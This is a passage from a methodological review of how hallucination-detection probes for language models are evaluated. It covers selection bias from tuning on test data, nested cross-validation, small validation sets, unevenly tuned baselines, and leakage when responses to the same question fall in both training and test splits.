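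The baselines that sample several responses had no layer to choose, but this hardly matters here because the probes beat them by at least 36.7 points. Aiersilan explains that these baselines had little chance of doing well because they were not given the answers to be judged, which came from the benchmarks. The accuracy comparison favoured the baselines, since Aiersilan used the best threshold for them and a fixed 0.5 for the probes. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the baseline INSIDE, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled responses differ, had an AUROC of 0.433, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy with the chosen threshold was still 52.8 per cent.

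Sometimes there is almost nothing to gain from choosing a layer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes had an AUROC above 0.996 at every layer beyond the first 30 per cent in all four models tested, so the best of these layers could beat another by at most 0.004. Researchers can also choose a layer without using the evaluation data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, so chance variation in the evaluation sets can't influence the choice.

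### Cross-validation and test splits used twice

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test data once. Every result comes from data the probe did not train on. But if the researcher does this for many settings and reports the highest average, they have used the same data both to choose the setting and to measure its performance.

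In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with probes for medical hallucinations. They ran five-fold cross-validation at every layer of four models and reported the best layer's average. They also compared two ways of measuring neuron activity at two positions in the text, for a total of roughly 128 combinations per model. With about 21,000 answers per model, the standard error was about 0.3 points, so picking the best combination could inflate the score by at most about 0.8 points. That can't explain their lead over the best baseline, which was at least 2.2 points.

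The number of neurons made more difference. The reported probes used a subset of the neurons in a layer. Probes that used the whole layer had lower AUROCs, and their lead over the best baseline ranged from 2.3 points to −0.6. Random subsets of 500 neurons did almost as well as the selected ones, so the size of the subset mattered more than which neurons were in it. In the table of baselines, the authors do not say how they chose the baselines' settings.

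Vankadaru and colleagues computed bootstrap confidence intervals to check whether a favourable split explained their results. The intervals are narrow, but they were computed with the chosen layer held fixed, so they can't show any bias from selecting that layer.

The problem would be larger with less data. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) reviews earlier work on this bias and cites findings that the bias grows with the number of settings searched and is worst with samples in the low hundreds. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which an inner set of folds is used to choose the setting and an outer set to measure its performance.

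*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ordinary and nested cross-validation for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested. For GPT-2-Large, the ordinary figure was lower, at 0.761 against 0.788. The paper concludes that its choice of settings did not inflate its results. This is weak evidence, because the ordinary figures used a fixed eight dimensions instead of the best of the ten values searched. The results also had a standard deviation of four to five points across folds, so the comparison could easily miss a bias of one point.

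A single test split can also be used both to choose a setting and to report the result. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, split their data into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and describe no validation set. Their detector, LapEigvals, uses the $k$ largest eigenvalues of a matrix derived from each of the model's attention maps, which record how much weight each token gives to the others. They tried five values of $k$ between 5 and 100 and kept the best result. They measured AUROC on the test split, so they appear to have chosen $k$ on that split too.

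One baseline, AttnEigvals, had the same search, while another, AttnLogDet, had no $k$ to choose. Binkowski and colleagues would probably have reported nearly the same table if they had fixed $k$ at 100, the largest value, in advance. In the main comparison of three models on six datasets, that value was best in 15 of 18 cases for LapEigvals and in 16 of 18 for AttnEigvals.

### The Grounding Probes audit

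In these studies, a reader has to estimate the bias from the size of the test set and the number of settings. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured it for part of their search. Their probe detects claims that the retrieved source passages don't support. It reads the hidden states of a second language model, the observer, which reads the passages, the question and the finished response. They averaged the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported stretches of text:

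$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{LettuceDetect} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{probe}.$$

On the test split of RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. The split had 2,700 responses, of which 34.9 per cent contained hallucinations.

Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha = 0.45$ from 21 values by comparing results on this same test split. They couldn't use the training data because both detectors were trained on it. The chosen weight gave an AUROC of 0.9240, while equal weights, which need no tuning, gave 0.9236. Tuning the weight therefore raised the AUROC by 0.0004, or 0.04 points.

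Choosing the weight on the test split had a larger effect on F1, which rose from 0.804 to 0.820. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags. Changing the weight shifts all the scores, so different responses end up above the fixed threshold of 0.5 even if their order barely changes. Most of the improvement was real, since F1 still rose by 0.012 on one random half of the test split when Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight on the other half.

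Besides the weight, the researchers also chose the pairing for the headline result, which was the best of eight from two sizes of LettuceDetect and four observers. In all, they had scored about 944 configurations on the test split. To measure the effect of selection, they randomly divided the test split in half, chose the best of 84 combinations of 21 weights and four observers on one half, and scored it on the other. Over 400 such divisions, the score on the half used for selection was too high by an average of 0.002 AUROC and 0.007 F1.

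If the errors had been independent, the bias would have been about ten times larger. Each half had 1,350 responses, about 470 of them hallucinated, so the standard error at an AUROC of 0.924 is about 0.9 points. Multiplying this by $c_k$, which is about 2.45 for 84 settings, gives a bias of about two points.

The measured bias was so much smaller because the 84 combinations were nearly the same detector. Weights of 0.45 and 0.50 put the responses in almost the same order, and every combination included the same LettuceDetect scores. If all 84 had been equally good, a bias of 0.2 points would imply a correlation of about 0.99 between their errors. Some combinations were probably too weak to be selected, which would also reduce the bias. Among the better ones, AUROC changed by at most 0.4 points between weights of 0.30 and 0.50 for any pairing, so luck could make one weight look only slightly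 better than another.

With a test set of 200 responses and the same share of hallucinations, the standard error would be 2.3 points instead of 0.9. The bias for the same 84 combinations would rise from 0.2 points to at least 0.5, and probably more, because noisier scores give weaker settings a better chance of scoring highest. The bias could be larger still for settings that differ more from one another, such as layers. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the highest score among 84 equally good settings would be about 1.8 points too high, which is as large as many published gains.

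The audit covered 84 of the 944 combinations. Rathmayr and colleagues also used test AUROC to choose how many components the probe uses, and report that their choice of 512 beat 256 by at most 0.7 points. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data. The highest AUROC in their records was 0.925, for a rule that multiplied scores instead of averaging them. They left this result out because they could not reproduce it; recomputing it from the stored scores gave 0.868. Someone who reported the highest of the 944 results would probably have published a mistake.

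LettuceDetect had no mixing weight to tune when it ran alone, so the comparison was not quite even. But the combination gained 6.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.0 to 7.0, and the measured bias is a thirtieth of that gain. The combination's lead over LUMINA, an earlier detector, was smaller. On responses from the two language models used in LUMINA's own tests, the combination scored 0.865, compared with LUMINA's reported 0.857. Rathmayr and colleagues do not claim an improvement over LUMINA.

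### If the effect is usually tiny

Tuning on the test split added a bias of only 0.2 points in this case, and it may be harmless in many papers with large test sets and similar settings. But nobody could have known the size of this bias without measuring it, and a choice that is harmless for one metric can matter for another. The weight that added 0.0004 to AUROC added 0.016 to F1. That raised the combination's F1 from 0.804 to 0.820, just above the 0.818 published for a newer version of LettuceDetect. Rathmayr and colleagues describe their result as matching the newer detector, not beating it.

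A researcher who has kept each setting's scores on the test responses can also measure the bias in minutes by repeating the experiment with random halves, which requires no retraining. The paper can report the result beside the gain, along with the number of settings tried, which readers need to calculate the worst case.

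## Settings chosen on a validation set

Researchers can avoid the selection bias described in the previous section by choosing a setting on validation data and scoring only that setting on the test data. Suppose again that a researcher trains probes on ten layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.80. The best layer may score 0.85 on the validation data by chance. That chance advantage doesn't carry over to new test responses, so the layer's test AUROC will average 0.80, and the researcher can report it without correcting for the choice.

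A gain is a difference between two detectors, and choosing settings on a validation set doesn't make that comparison fair. The new detector may have used labels that the older one didn't, or been tuned over more settings. If the validation set is small, the choice of settings is also partly random, and a single split can't show how much this affects the result.

HaloScope, the detector that trains on unlabelled responses and uses 100 validation pairs to choose its settings, shows most of these problems. Du and colleagues also seem to have made one choice on the test data. A researcher can read the hidden state at several points in each layer of a language model, and Du and colleagues picked the point after comparing three of them in a table whose best figures are identical to their main results. With OPT-6.7b, the chosen point gave an AUROC 4.2 points higher on TruthfulQA and 5.3 points higher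 on TyDiQA-GP than the point they used for LLaMA-2-7b-chat. Each model had the same best point on both datasets, so luck probably explains little of the difference.

### Labels used only for tuning

The 100 validation pairs gave HaloScope an advantage that most of the other detectors in Du and colleagues' comparison lacked. One of the paper's own experiments gives an idea of what it was worth. Instead of choosing a layer, Du and colleagues added up the scores from all the layers, which needs no labels. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

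| | LLaMA-2, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2, TyDiQA-GP | OPT, TruthfulQA | OPT, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, chosen layer | 78.64 | 94.04 | 73.17 | 80.98 |
| HaloScope, all layers added | 65.82 | 87.62 | 62.98 | 70.03 |
| Best other detector | 67.95 | 80.38 | 63.91 | 75.28 |

HaloScope leads in all four columns when labels are used to choose a layer, but in only one when all layers are added together. This comparison overstates the value of the labels, because adding up layers is a poor way to avoid choosing one. Du and colleagues found that the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 14th, work best on TruthfulQA. Fixing a middle layer in advance would probably have kept much of the lead without any labels, but the paper doesn't report that version.

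It also doesn't report a classifier trained directly on the 100 validation pairs, which is the obvious comparison because it would use the same labels. The LOTUS paper's results suggest that such a classifier might do well. Sharma and colleagues trained LOTUS on 5 per cent of the training questions, which is at most about 30 questions on TruthfulQA and 16 on TyDiQA-GP, with ten labelled responses to each. It beat HaloScope by between 7 and 17 points across two models and both datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because 30 questions with ten responses each give 300 labels, and Sharma and colleagues had an interest in LOTUS doing well. Still, a hundred labels are probably enough to matter. In *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train part of a detector on only 25 labelled questions from a new domain, and report that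 combining it with detectors from other domains raises AUROC by 6.8 per cent.

Calling HaloScope "unsupervised" is misleading, because a reader who sees that word in a results table will assume that the detector can be set up with no labels. Using labels doesn't make it a bad detector. A hundred labels take little work to collect, and a user who has them should use them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) more carefully describes its TopK score, which is based on token probabilities across several sampled responses, as one that "uses no supervised training labels but requires threshold calibration".

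### Tuned detectors against default ones

Du and colleagues ran the older detectors with the default settings from their original papers, which they describe as a way to ensure a fair comparison. Defaults do protect the older detectors from careless changes, but the authors of those papers chose them for other models and datasets. They can also differ between papers on the same method. Du and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.5, following the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper on semantic entropy used 1.0. (Temperature controls how much the sampled responses vary, which is exactly what semantic entropy measures.)

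For a more even comparison in an appendix to the HaloScope paper, Du and colleagues used scores from three of the older detectors, instead of HaloScope's, to guess which training responses were hallucinated. They then trained the same kind of classifier on those guesses and chose its settings on the same 100 validation pairs. SelfCheckGPT scores an answer by whether other sampled responses contradict it, and CCS* looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

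| Detector | TruthfulQA, default | TruthfulQA, tuned | TyDiQA-GP, default | TyDiQA-GP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 65.98 | 73.89 | 77.06 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.95 | 57.38 | 48.79 | 52.47 |
| CCS* | 67.95 | 69.13 | 80.38 | 82.83 |
| HaloScope | | 78.64 | | 94.04 |

Every older detector improved by 1.2 to 4.4 points. HaloScope's lead over CCS* fell from 10.7 points to 9.5 on TruthfulQA and from 13.7 to 11.2 on TyDiQA-GP. The added classifier may account for part of the improvement, so the effect of tuning alone is uncertain. Most of HaloScope's lead remained, though the same changes might have eliminated a lead of two points.

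A detector can also be poorly tuned when a later paper uses it as a baseline. When Sharma and colleagues ran HaloScope with two newer models on four datasets, it beat all five of the other label-free detectors in only two of eight cases. Their implementation details cover HARP and ACT-ViT, but not how they chose HaloScope's settings. The models, responses and labels also differed from those in HaloScope's original evaluation, so poor tuning is only one possible explanation.

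ACT-ViT compresses each response to a fixed number of token positions, 100 by default. Sharma and colleagues used 20 because their responses were short, then repeated the Qwen runs with 100. With 100 positions, ACT-ViT's AUROC on TyDiQA-GP rose from 82.82 to 84.05 per cent, which cut LOTUS's lead from 5.0 points to 3.8. On TruthfulQA it rose by only a quarter of a point.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that sample several responses to a question and measure how well the responses agree. All such detectors start from the same table of pairwise agreement, so Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on these tables and true labels to estimate the best AUROC that any of them could achieve. The best existing method came close to this ceiling in every experiment, across three language models and two datasets. But the best method changed between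 experiments, and they note that getting this close depends on having enough validation data to choose the method and its settings. A paper that uses one of these methods as its baseline, at default settings, may therefore report a gain that would have disappeared against a different older method.

### The effect of a tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting performance as a function of the number of settings tried. Suppose a researcher has measured $N$ settings and sorted their scores from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(N)}$. Someone who tries $n$ settings at random and keeps the best can expect a score of

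$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the best of the $n$ draws is the $i$-th score. In one of their examples, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression did better than a neural network when each had up to ten tries, and the neural network did better with more.

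LOTUS gives a worked example for hallucination detection. It reads nine consecutive layers, and Sharma and colleagues tested eight such windows with LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. The AUROCs ranged from 87.84 to 91.57 per cent. Putting the eight values into the formula gives:

| Windows tried | Expected AUROC of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 90.9 |
| 8 | 91.4 |

A researcher who tries eight random windows for LOTUS and keeps the best can expect to score 1.9 points higher than one who tries a single random window, with the same detector. Judging by these averages over five runs, the better window really is better, so the gain will reappear on new data, unlike one produced by selection bias. But it isn't evidence for a new method, because anyone could have had it by tuning the old one.

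### How much LOTUS depends on its settings

Sharma and colleagues published enough variants of LOTUS to compare its settings with one another. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1-8B when one setting changes and the others stay fixed:

| Setting | Values tried | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Random forest, logistic regression | 79.38–89.19 | 76.97–82.49 |
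| Layer window | Eight windows of nine layers | 87.84–91.57 | 79.49–85.64 |
| Summaries of the tokens | Six combinations | 88.59–89.32 | 80.00–83.23 |
| Directions kept across features | 8 to 128 | 88.13–89.26 | 81.06–82.70 |
| Directions kept across layers | 1 to 9 | 88.95–89.82 | 81.32–82.81 |

On TruthfulQA, the classifier matters most. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowers AUROC by 9.8 points, which takes LOTUS from level with ACT-ViT (89.07) to level with HARP (79.58). On TyDiQA-GP, the layer window matters slightly more than the classifier. On TriviaQA, which has far more training questions, logistic regression is slightly better than the random forest for both language models.

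The loss on TruthfulQA may have more to do with overfitting than with logistic regression itself. Each response has 896 features, but the training set has at most about 600 questions. When Sharma and colleagues gave logistic regression only the 256 features that describe changes between layers, its AUROC rose from 79.38 to 83.14. A stronger penalty on large weights might also have helped, as it did for the semantic entropy probes in the previous section, but the paper doesn't report trying different penalties.

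LOTUS's headline method, a particular way of compressing the hidden states, may not be the source of its lead over HARP. Sharma and colleagues also compressed the states along random directions and passed the result to the same forest. This beat HARP by 2 to 5 points with both language models on both TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. Ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, came within a point of LOTUS in all four cases. The lead therefore seems to come mostly from the forest and the nine layers. HARP reads only the last layer and uses a small neural network instead of a forest. The lead still holds for anyone choosing between the two detectors as released.

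LOTUS has no validation set, so the window, classifier and numbers of directions used throughout must have been chosen some other way. The paper justifies the window, blocks 15 to 23, by citing earlier research that found the most useful information in the middle layers. It does not say what data, if any, were used to choose the window's exact position or the other settings.

For Qwen on TyDiQA-GP, the reported window is the best of the six tried, and it contains the layers that worked best individually. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best window scores 2.2 points higher than the reported one on TruthfulQA and 3.2 points higher on TyDiQA-GP. This is what one would expect if the window was chosen from Qwen's results or taken from the earlier research. It can't have been chosen to improve LLaMA's results. The number of directions kept across layers also seems not to have been chosen to improve the results,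 since some other number did slightly better in each of the four cases tested.

Using the same setting for all eight combinations of model and dataset limits selection bias, because chance errors on different datasets tend to cancel, but it also lowers performance somewhat. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, LOTUS leads ACT-ViT by 0.12 points. Tuning the window for each dataset could have raised the reported gain to 2.5 points.

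### Choosing with a hundred examples

On a validation set with 50 hallucinated and 50 correct responses, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Two settings scored on the same responses share much of this error, so part of it cancels when they are compared. Suppose their true AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.78 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the worse setting scores higher 16 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, which is more plausible for settings that use distant layers, the worse setting scores higher a third of the time.

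Validation scores can be more misleading when there are more settings to compare. Suppose ten settings have true AUROCs with a standard deviation of two points, and the error they don't share, measured on 100 validation responses, also has a standard deviation of two points. The winner will lead the average on the validation data by 4.4 points, using the best-of-many calculation from the previous section. Half of that lead is real, so its test AUROC will lead by 2.2 points. The setting with the highest true AUROC would lead by 3.1. With 1,000 validation responses, the winner's real lead would be about 2.9.

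Choosing settings on a small validation set makes a detector worse on average, which lowers the new method's reported gain. It inflates the gain only when the single choice of settings a paper reports happens to be good, and a reader can't tell from one split whether that happened.

The HaloScope paper contains some hints. Du and colleagues retrained the detector on random subsets of the 512 unlabelled TruthfulQA responses and got these AUROCs:

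| Unlabelled responses | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 512 (main result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 73.3 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

They read this as a slight loss of performance with less data. But AUROC doesn't rise steadily from 100 to 500 responses, and then it jumps by 3.1 points when twelve more are added. Those twelve unlabelled responses are very unlikely to explain the jump. More likely, training varies by a few points from run to run and the main result comes from one of the better runs, or the chosen settings suit the full set of 512 in particular.

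The HaloScope paper also repeats the experiment with one other random split. HaloScope scored 76.39 on TruthfulQA, 2.3 points lower than in the main results, and about a point higher on TyDiQA-GP. The TruthfulQA test set has only about 204 questions, which gives a standard error of at least three points, so a change of this size is not surprising. The scores of some older detectors changed more. Semantic entropy fell from 62.17 to 56.62, and a method that asks the model to judge its own answer rose from 51.81 to 56.81.

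Du and colleagues take the second split as evidence of statistical significance. Two splits are too few to establish that, but HaloScope led the best older detector by 10.7 points in one and 11.2 in the other, and luck with the split can't explain a lead that large. Two splits would provide almost no evidence about whether a two-point lead was due to luck.

It is possible to guarantee that a choice made on validation data will hold up, but the guarantees are weak. Xue and colleagues prove one for their own detector, which consults a second language model when the first model's sampled responses neither clearly agree nor clearly disagree. It has the form

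$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\ \ge\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{validation}}-2\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log|T_1|+\log|T_2|}{\min(n_{\text{neg}},n_{\text{pos}})}},$$

where $|T_1|$ and $|T_2|$ are the numbers of candidates in the two sets searched, and $n_{\text{neg}}$ and $n_{\text{pos}}$ are the numbers of validation examples in each class. With 20 candidates in each set and 50 examples in each class, $2\epsilon$ is 0.69, so a validation AUROC of 0.80 guarantees only that the test AUROC is at least 0.11. Bringing $2\epsilon$ down to two points would take about 60,000 examples in each class. The bound has to cover the worst case, and actual losses are far smaller, as the calculations above suggest. It does get two things right: the rarer class limits the precision, and the number of candidates matters only through its logarithm.

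### Settings reused on new splits

Researchers who want a standard deviation often choose the settings once, on the first split, and then train and test the detector with those settings on several new splits. This saves a lot of computation but creates two problems.

The reported spread leaves out the variation that comes from choosing the settings. In the earlier example, two settings differed by two points and the worse one was chosen 16 per cent of the time. Each choice would give a different average AUROC, but five runs with the same setting can't show this difference. The error bars describe how a detector with those settings varies, whereas a user with new data would have to choose again.

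The other problem is that validation examples reappear as test examples. If a researcher chooses settings on 100 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and then draws new test sets from all 817, about 12 per cent of each test set will be questions used to choose the settings. In the example with ten settings, the winner's validation lead was 2.2 points too high. AUROC changes roughly in proportion to the share of responses affected, so the test AUROC would be about 0.3 points too high, which matters for a gain of half a point but hardly for a gain of five points.

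*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) examines a similar practice. Researchers comparing classifiers on a popular group of small datasets used 100 fixed splits of each dataset, chose settings on the first five, and applied the median values to all 100. Cawley and Talbot found that this gave overly favourable results compared with choosing settings afresh on each split's training data. They also found that overfitting the choice of settings often affected performance as much as switching learning algorithms. Their datasets did not involve language models, but many were about as small as the ones researchers use for probes.

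Pawar and colleagues avoid the second problem. Some of their detectors group sampled responses by meaning, using a threshold for how similar two responses must be to share a group. They chose this threshold for each dataset on validation data, fixed it before running five-fold cross-validation, and kept the validation examples out of all five folds. Their confidence intervals still don't include the uncertainty from choosing the threshold.

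They also reused the chosen values when comparing language models, which can make a baseline look weaker than it is. On a set of financial summaries, for 99 per cent of the hallucinated queries, all the sampled responses fell into a single group, which makes semantic entropy zero. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on this dataset, no better than guessing. A related score that uses the same similarities without any threshold reached 0.750, so the grouping evidently discarded a usable signal. A stricter threshold might have recovered some of it, so comparing a new detector with standard semantic entropy on this dataset could overstate the detector's gain.

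### Choosing again in every split

To include the choice of settings in the error bars, the researcher repeats that choice for each split. This means setting the test data aside, choosing the settings using only the rest, training the detector with those settings, and scoring it once on the test data. When cross-validation supplies both the test data and the data for choosing settings, this procedure is the nested cross-validation mentioned in the previous section.

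Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned a support vector machine by ordinary cross-validation on simulated genetic data and took the error rate of the best settings as the result. The two classes in the data did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50 per cent. In 38 per cent of the simulated datasets, the estimated error rate was below 30 per cent, low enough to make the classifier look useful. Nested cross-validation gave estimates close to the error rate on independent test data.

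The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning, which is what a user who has to tune the detector on new data needs to know. People sometimes object that it doesn't describe any particular detector, which is true, since the settings may differ from one split to the next. To get a detector for actual use, the researcher runs the selection once more on all the data.

Nested selection is practical for simple probes. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 33 layers, it takes 825 fits plus five final ones, and each logistic regression on stored hidden states is quick to fit. For a detector like ACT-ViT, which trains a transformer on up to 122 gigabytes of stored data per model on TriviaQA, the same search would take a lot of computation. Fixing the settings on datasets that play no part in the reported comparison takes less, but a window that suits one model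 can lower the score on another by two or three points, as the LLaMA results for LOTUS show.

Li, Wu and colleagues use cross-fitting to solve a version of the same problem inside their detector, AdaST. AdaST takes a weighted combination of detectors trained on other domains and one trained on a few labelled questions from the new domain. Scoring the new detector on the questions it was trained on would make it look better than it is and give it too much weight. So they divide the labelled questions into folds, and score each fold with a version of the new detector trained on the other folds. They choose the weights from these scores, then retrain the new detector on all the labelled questions.

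Rathmayr and colleagues chose the mixing weight for their combined detector on the test split, which introduces a very small bias. Cross-fitting would have removed this bias, but they would have had to retrain both parts of the detector for every fold.

### Adding the new detector to a pool

Even with equal tuning, comparing a new detector with several old ones doesn't show whether having the new one would help anyone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) devised a test of this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers had hoped that probes trained on these features would outperform probes trained on the hidden states.

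Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets and a pool of standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the classifier with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added sparse autoencoder probes to the pool and repeated the procedure. The probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently raise the test AUROC. The researchers also found no consistent advantage with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

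The test accounts for unequal tuning because it uses the best of the old methods on each dataset. It also reveals wins that are due to chance, because a new probe chosen only for a lucky score on the validation data will not improve the test AUROC.

Choosing between detectors on a validation set can also reveal a benefit that an average hides. Suppose a new detector is four points better than the old one on half the datasets and four points worse on the other half, so its average gain is zero. Choosing the better detector for each dataset would gain an average of two points over using the old one alone. With 50 validation examples of each class and a correlation of 0.9 between the two detectors' errors, the gain would still be about 1.9 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the choice would be wrong almost a fifth of the time, and the gain would fall to about 1.2 points.

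When validation data is scarce, the pool test can understate the gain from a new detector, even one that is slightly better everywhere, because each detector added to the pool makes it easier to pick the wrong one by chance. A new detector that only matches the best of the old ones might still be worth having if it is faster or needs fewer labels, which the test doesn't measure.

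## Questions, entities and documents shared between training and test data

A researcher who chooses every setting without using the test data can still report an AUROC that is too high if the training and test data share something that the training data would not share with a user's data. In hallucination detection, they often share questions. Researchers sample several responses to each question, and some then assign the responses to training or test data one at a time. This answer-level split puts most questions in both the training and test data. A question-level split keeps all the responses to a question together.

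### Recognising the question

Suppose a language model answers the same question ten times and gets it wrong nine times. A probe is trained on seven of those responses, mostly labelled hallucinated, and the other three go into the test set. All ten hidden states reflect the same prompt and topic, so the probe can give the three test responses high hallucination scores because they resemble the seven, even if it has learned no general sign of hallucination. This advantage would disappear in use, because a user's question would normally be new and have no labelled responses in the training data.

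With ten responses per question and 75 per cent of responses in training, a question stays on one side only if all ten responses land there. The probability that it ends up on both sides is

$$1-0.75^{10}-0.25^{10}\approx 0.944.$$

In the LOTUS paper, Sharma and colleagues counted the overlap between training and test data on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP and found it was 92.6 to 95.7 per cent.

The overlap affects an even larger share of test responses than of questions, because nearly all the questions that avoid it have all ten responses in training and so contribute nothing to the test set. A test response has no other response to its question in training only if the other nine are also in the test set, which has a probability of $0.25^9$, or about four in a million. On average, 6.75 of the nine are in training. Even with two responses per question, three quarters of test responses would have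 the other response in training.

How much a detector gains from sharing questions between training and test data depends on how similar the labels are within a question. Suppose nine in ten responses are hallucinated for half of the questions (the hard ones), and one in ten for the other half (the easy ones). A detector learns these shares from the training responses and gives every response to a question the same score. A random hallucinated response comes from a hard question 90 per cent of the time, and a random correct response comes from an easy question 90 per cent of the time. The detector therefore scores the hallucinated response higher in 81 per cent of pairs and ties in 18 per cent, for an AUROC of 0.90. Yet it can't distinguish correct from hallucinated responses to the same question, and it has no information about new questions.

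### The same detectors under both splits

Sharma and colleagues tested three trained detectors under both splits, keeping the responses, labels, features and training procedure the same. These are the increases in AUROC, in points, when they changed from a question-level to an answer-level split:

| Model and detector | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HARP | 13.30 | 7.62 | 3.75 | 11.85 |
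| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LOTUS | 11.85 | 6.20 | 2.36 | 6.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ACT-ViT | 3.81 | 2.18 | 0.82 | 3.99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, HARP | 6.00 | 5.26 | 5.54 | 10.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LOTUS | 6.60 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 7.58 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ACT-ViT | 4.41 | 1.61 | 1.86 | 5.29 |

AUROC rose in all 24 cases, by an average of 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT. These increases match or exceed many published gains.

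A small part of the rise may come from more varied training data, which would also help on new questions, rather than from leakage. Under the answer-level split, the detectors train on some responses to practically all the eligible questions, a third more questions than under the question-level split, which uses three quarters of them. When Sharma and colleagues doubled the number of training questions for LOTUS, from half to all of them, AUROC rose by only 1.5 to 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. A third more questions would probably add about a point at most, while the measured rises for LOTUS on those datasets were 5.2 to 7.6 points.

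HARP and LOTUS rose most on NQ-Open with Qwen, and the way its questions were divided may help explain why. Under both splits, the 3,250 questions that Qwen always got wrong seem to have gone into the test set and none into training. If so, under the answer-level split nearly every correct test response came from a question in the training data, while about 98 per cent of the hallucinated ones came from questions that were not. A detector that only separated questions seen in training from unseen ones would have an AUROC of about 0.99. These detectors were not trained to do that, but a probe that has memorised correct responses will give low scores to similar responses and middling scores to unfamiliar ones.

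Sharma and colleagues do not explain why ACT-ViT gained the least from leakage, but the resolution of its input may be part of the reason. On TyDiQA-GP, leakage added 5.9 points in the extra Qwen runs with 100 token positions and 4.0 in the main runs with 20. On TruthfulQA the two figures were closer, at 2.5 and 2.2. More detail may make a question easier to recognise. Because leakage adds more at 100 positions, the answer-level split exaggerates the benefit of using them. On TyDiQA-GP, going from 20 positions to 100 appears to add 3.1 points under the answer-level split, but it adds only 1.2 under the question-level split.

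### Effects on gains and rankings

Leakage raises some detectors' scores more than others', so it changes the gains between them. With Qwen on NQ-Open, LOTUS leads ACT-ViT by 0.18 points under the question-level split and by 8.22 under the answer-level split. On TyDiQA-GP, HARP trails ACT-ViT by 2.9 points with Qwen and 4.4 with LLaMA under the question-level split, but leads it by 4.9 and 0.9 points under the answer-level split.

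Leakage can distort a comparison with a label-free detector even more, because such a detector learns nothing from the training data, so overlap with the test data can't raise its score. With Qwen on NQ-Open, the best label-free detector compared is Lexical Similarity, which measures how far the sampled responses agree in wording. HARP leads it by 1.8 points under the question-level split. If Lexical Similarity scores about the same under the other split, as it should, HARP's lead grows to 15 points.

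Repeating the experiment with new seeds would not reveal the problem. The standard deviation over five runs was smaller under the answer-level split in 20 of the 24 combinations of detector, model and dataset. For HARP on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, it fell from 2.87 points to 0.95. This is expected because an answer-level test set contains responses to nearly every eligible question, so a new split barely changes the mix of easy and hard questions. A reader who knows only the mean, the standard deviation and the size of the test set would find the leaky results more convincing, because they are higher and vary less.

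These measurements come from one preprint, which tested two language models and used labels assigned by a program. The question-level split did not consistently favour LOTUS, the preprint's own detector. LOTUS would have done better against ACT-ViT under the answer-level split in all eight comparisons, but the question-level split raised its average lead over HARP from 5.5 points to 7.1.

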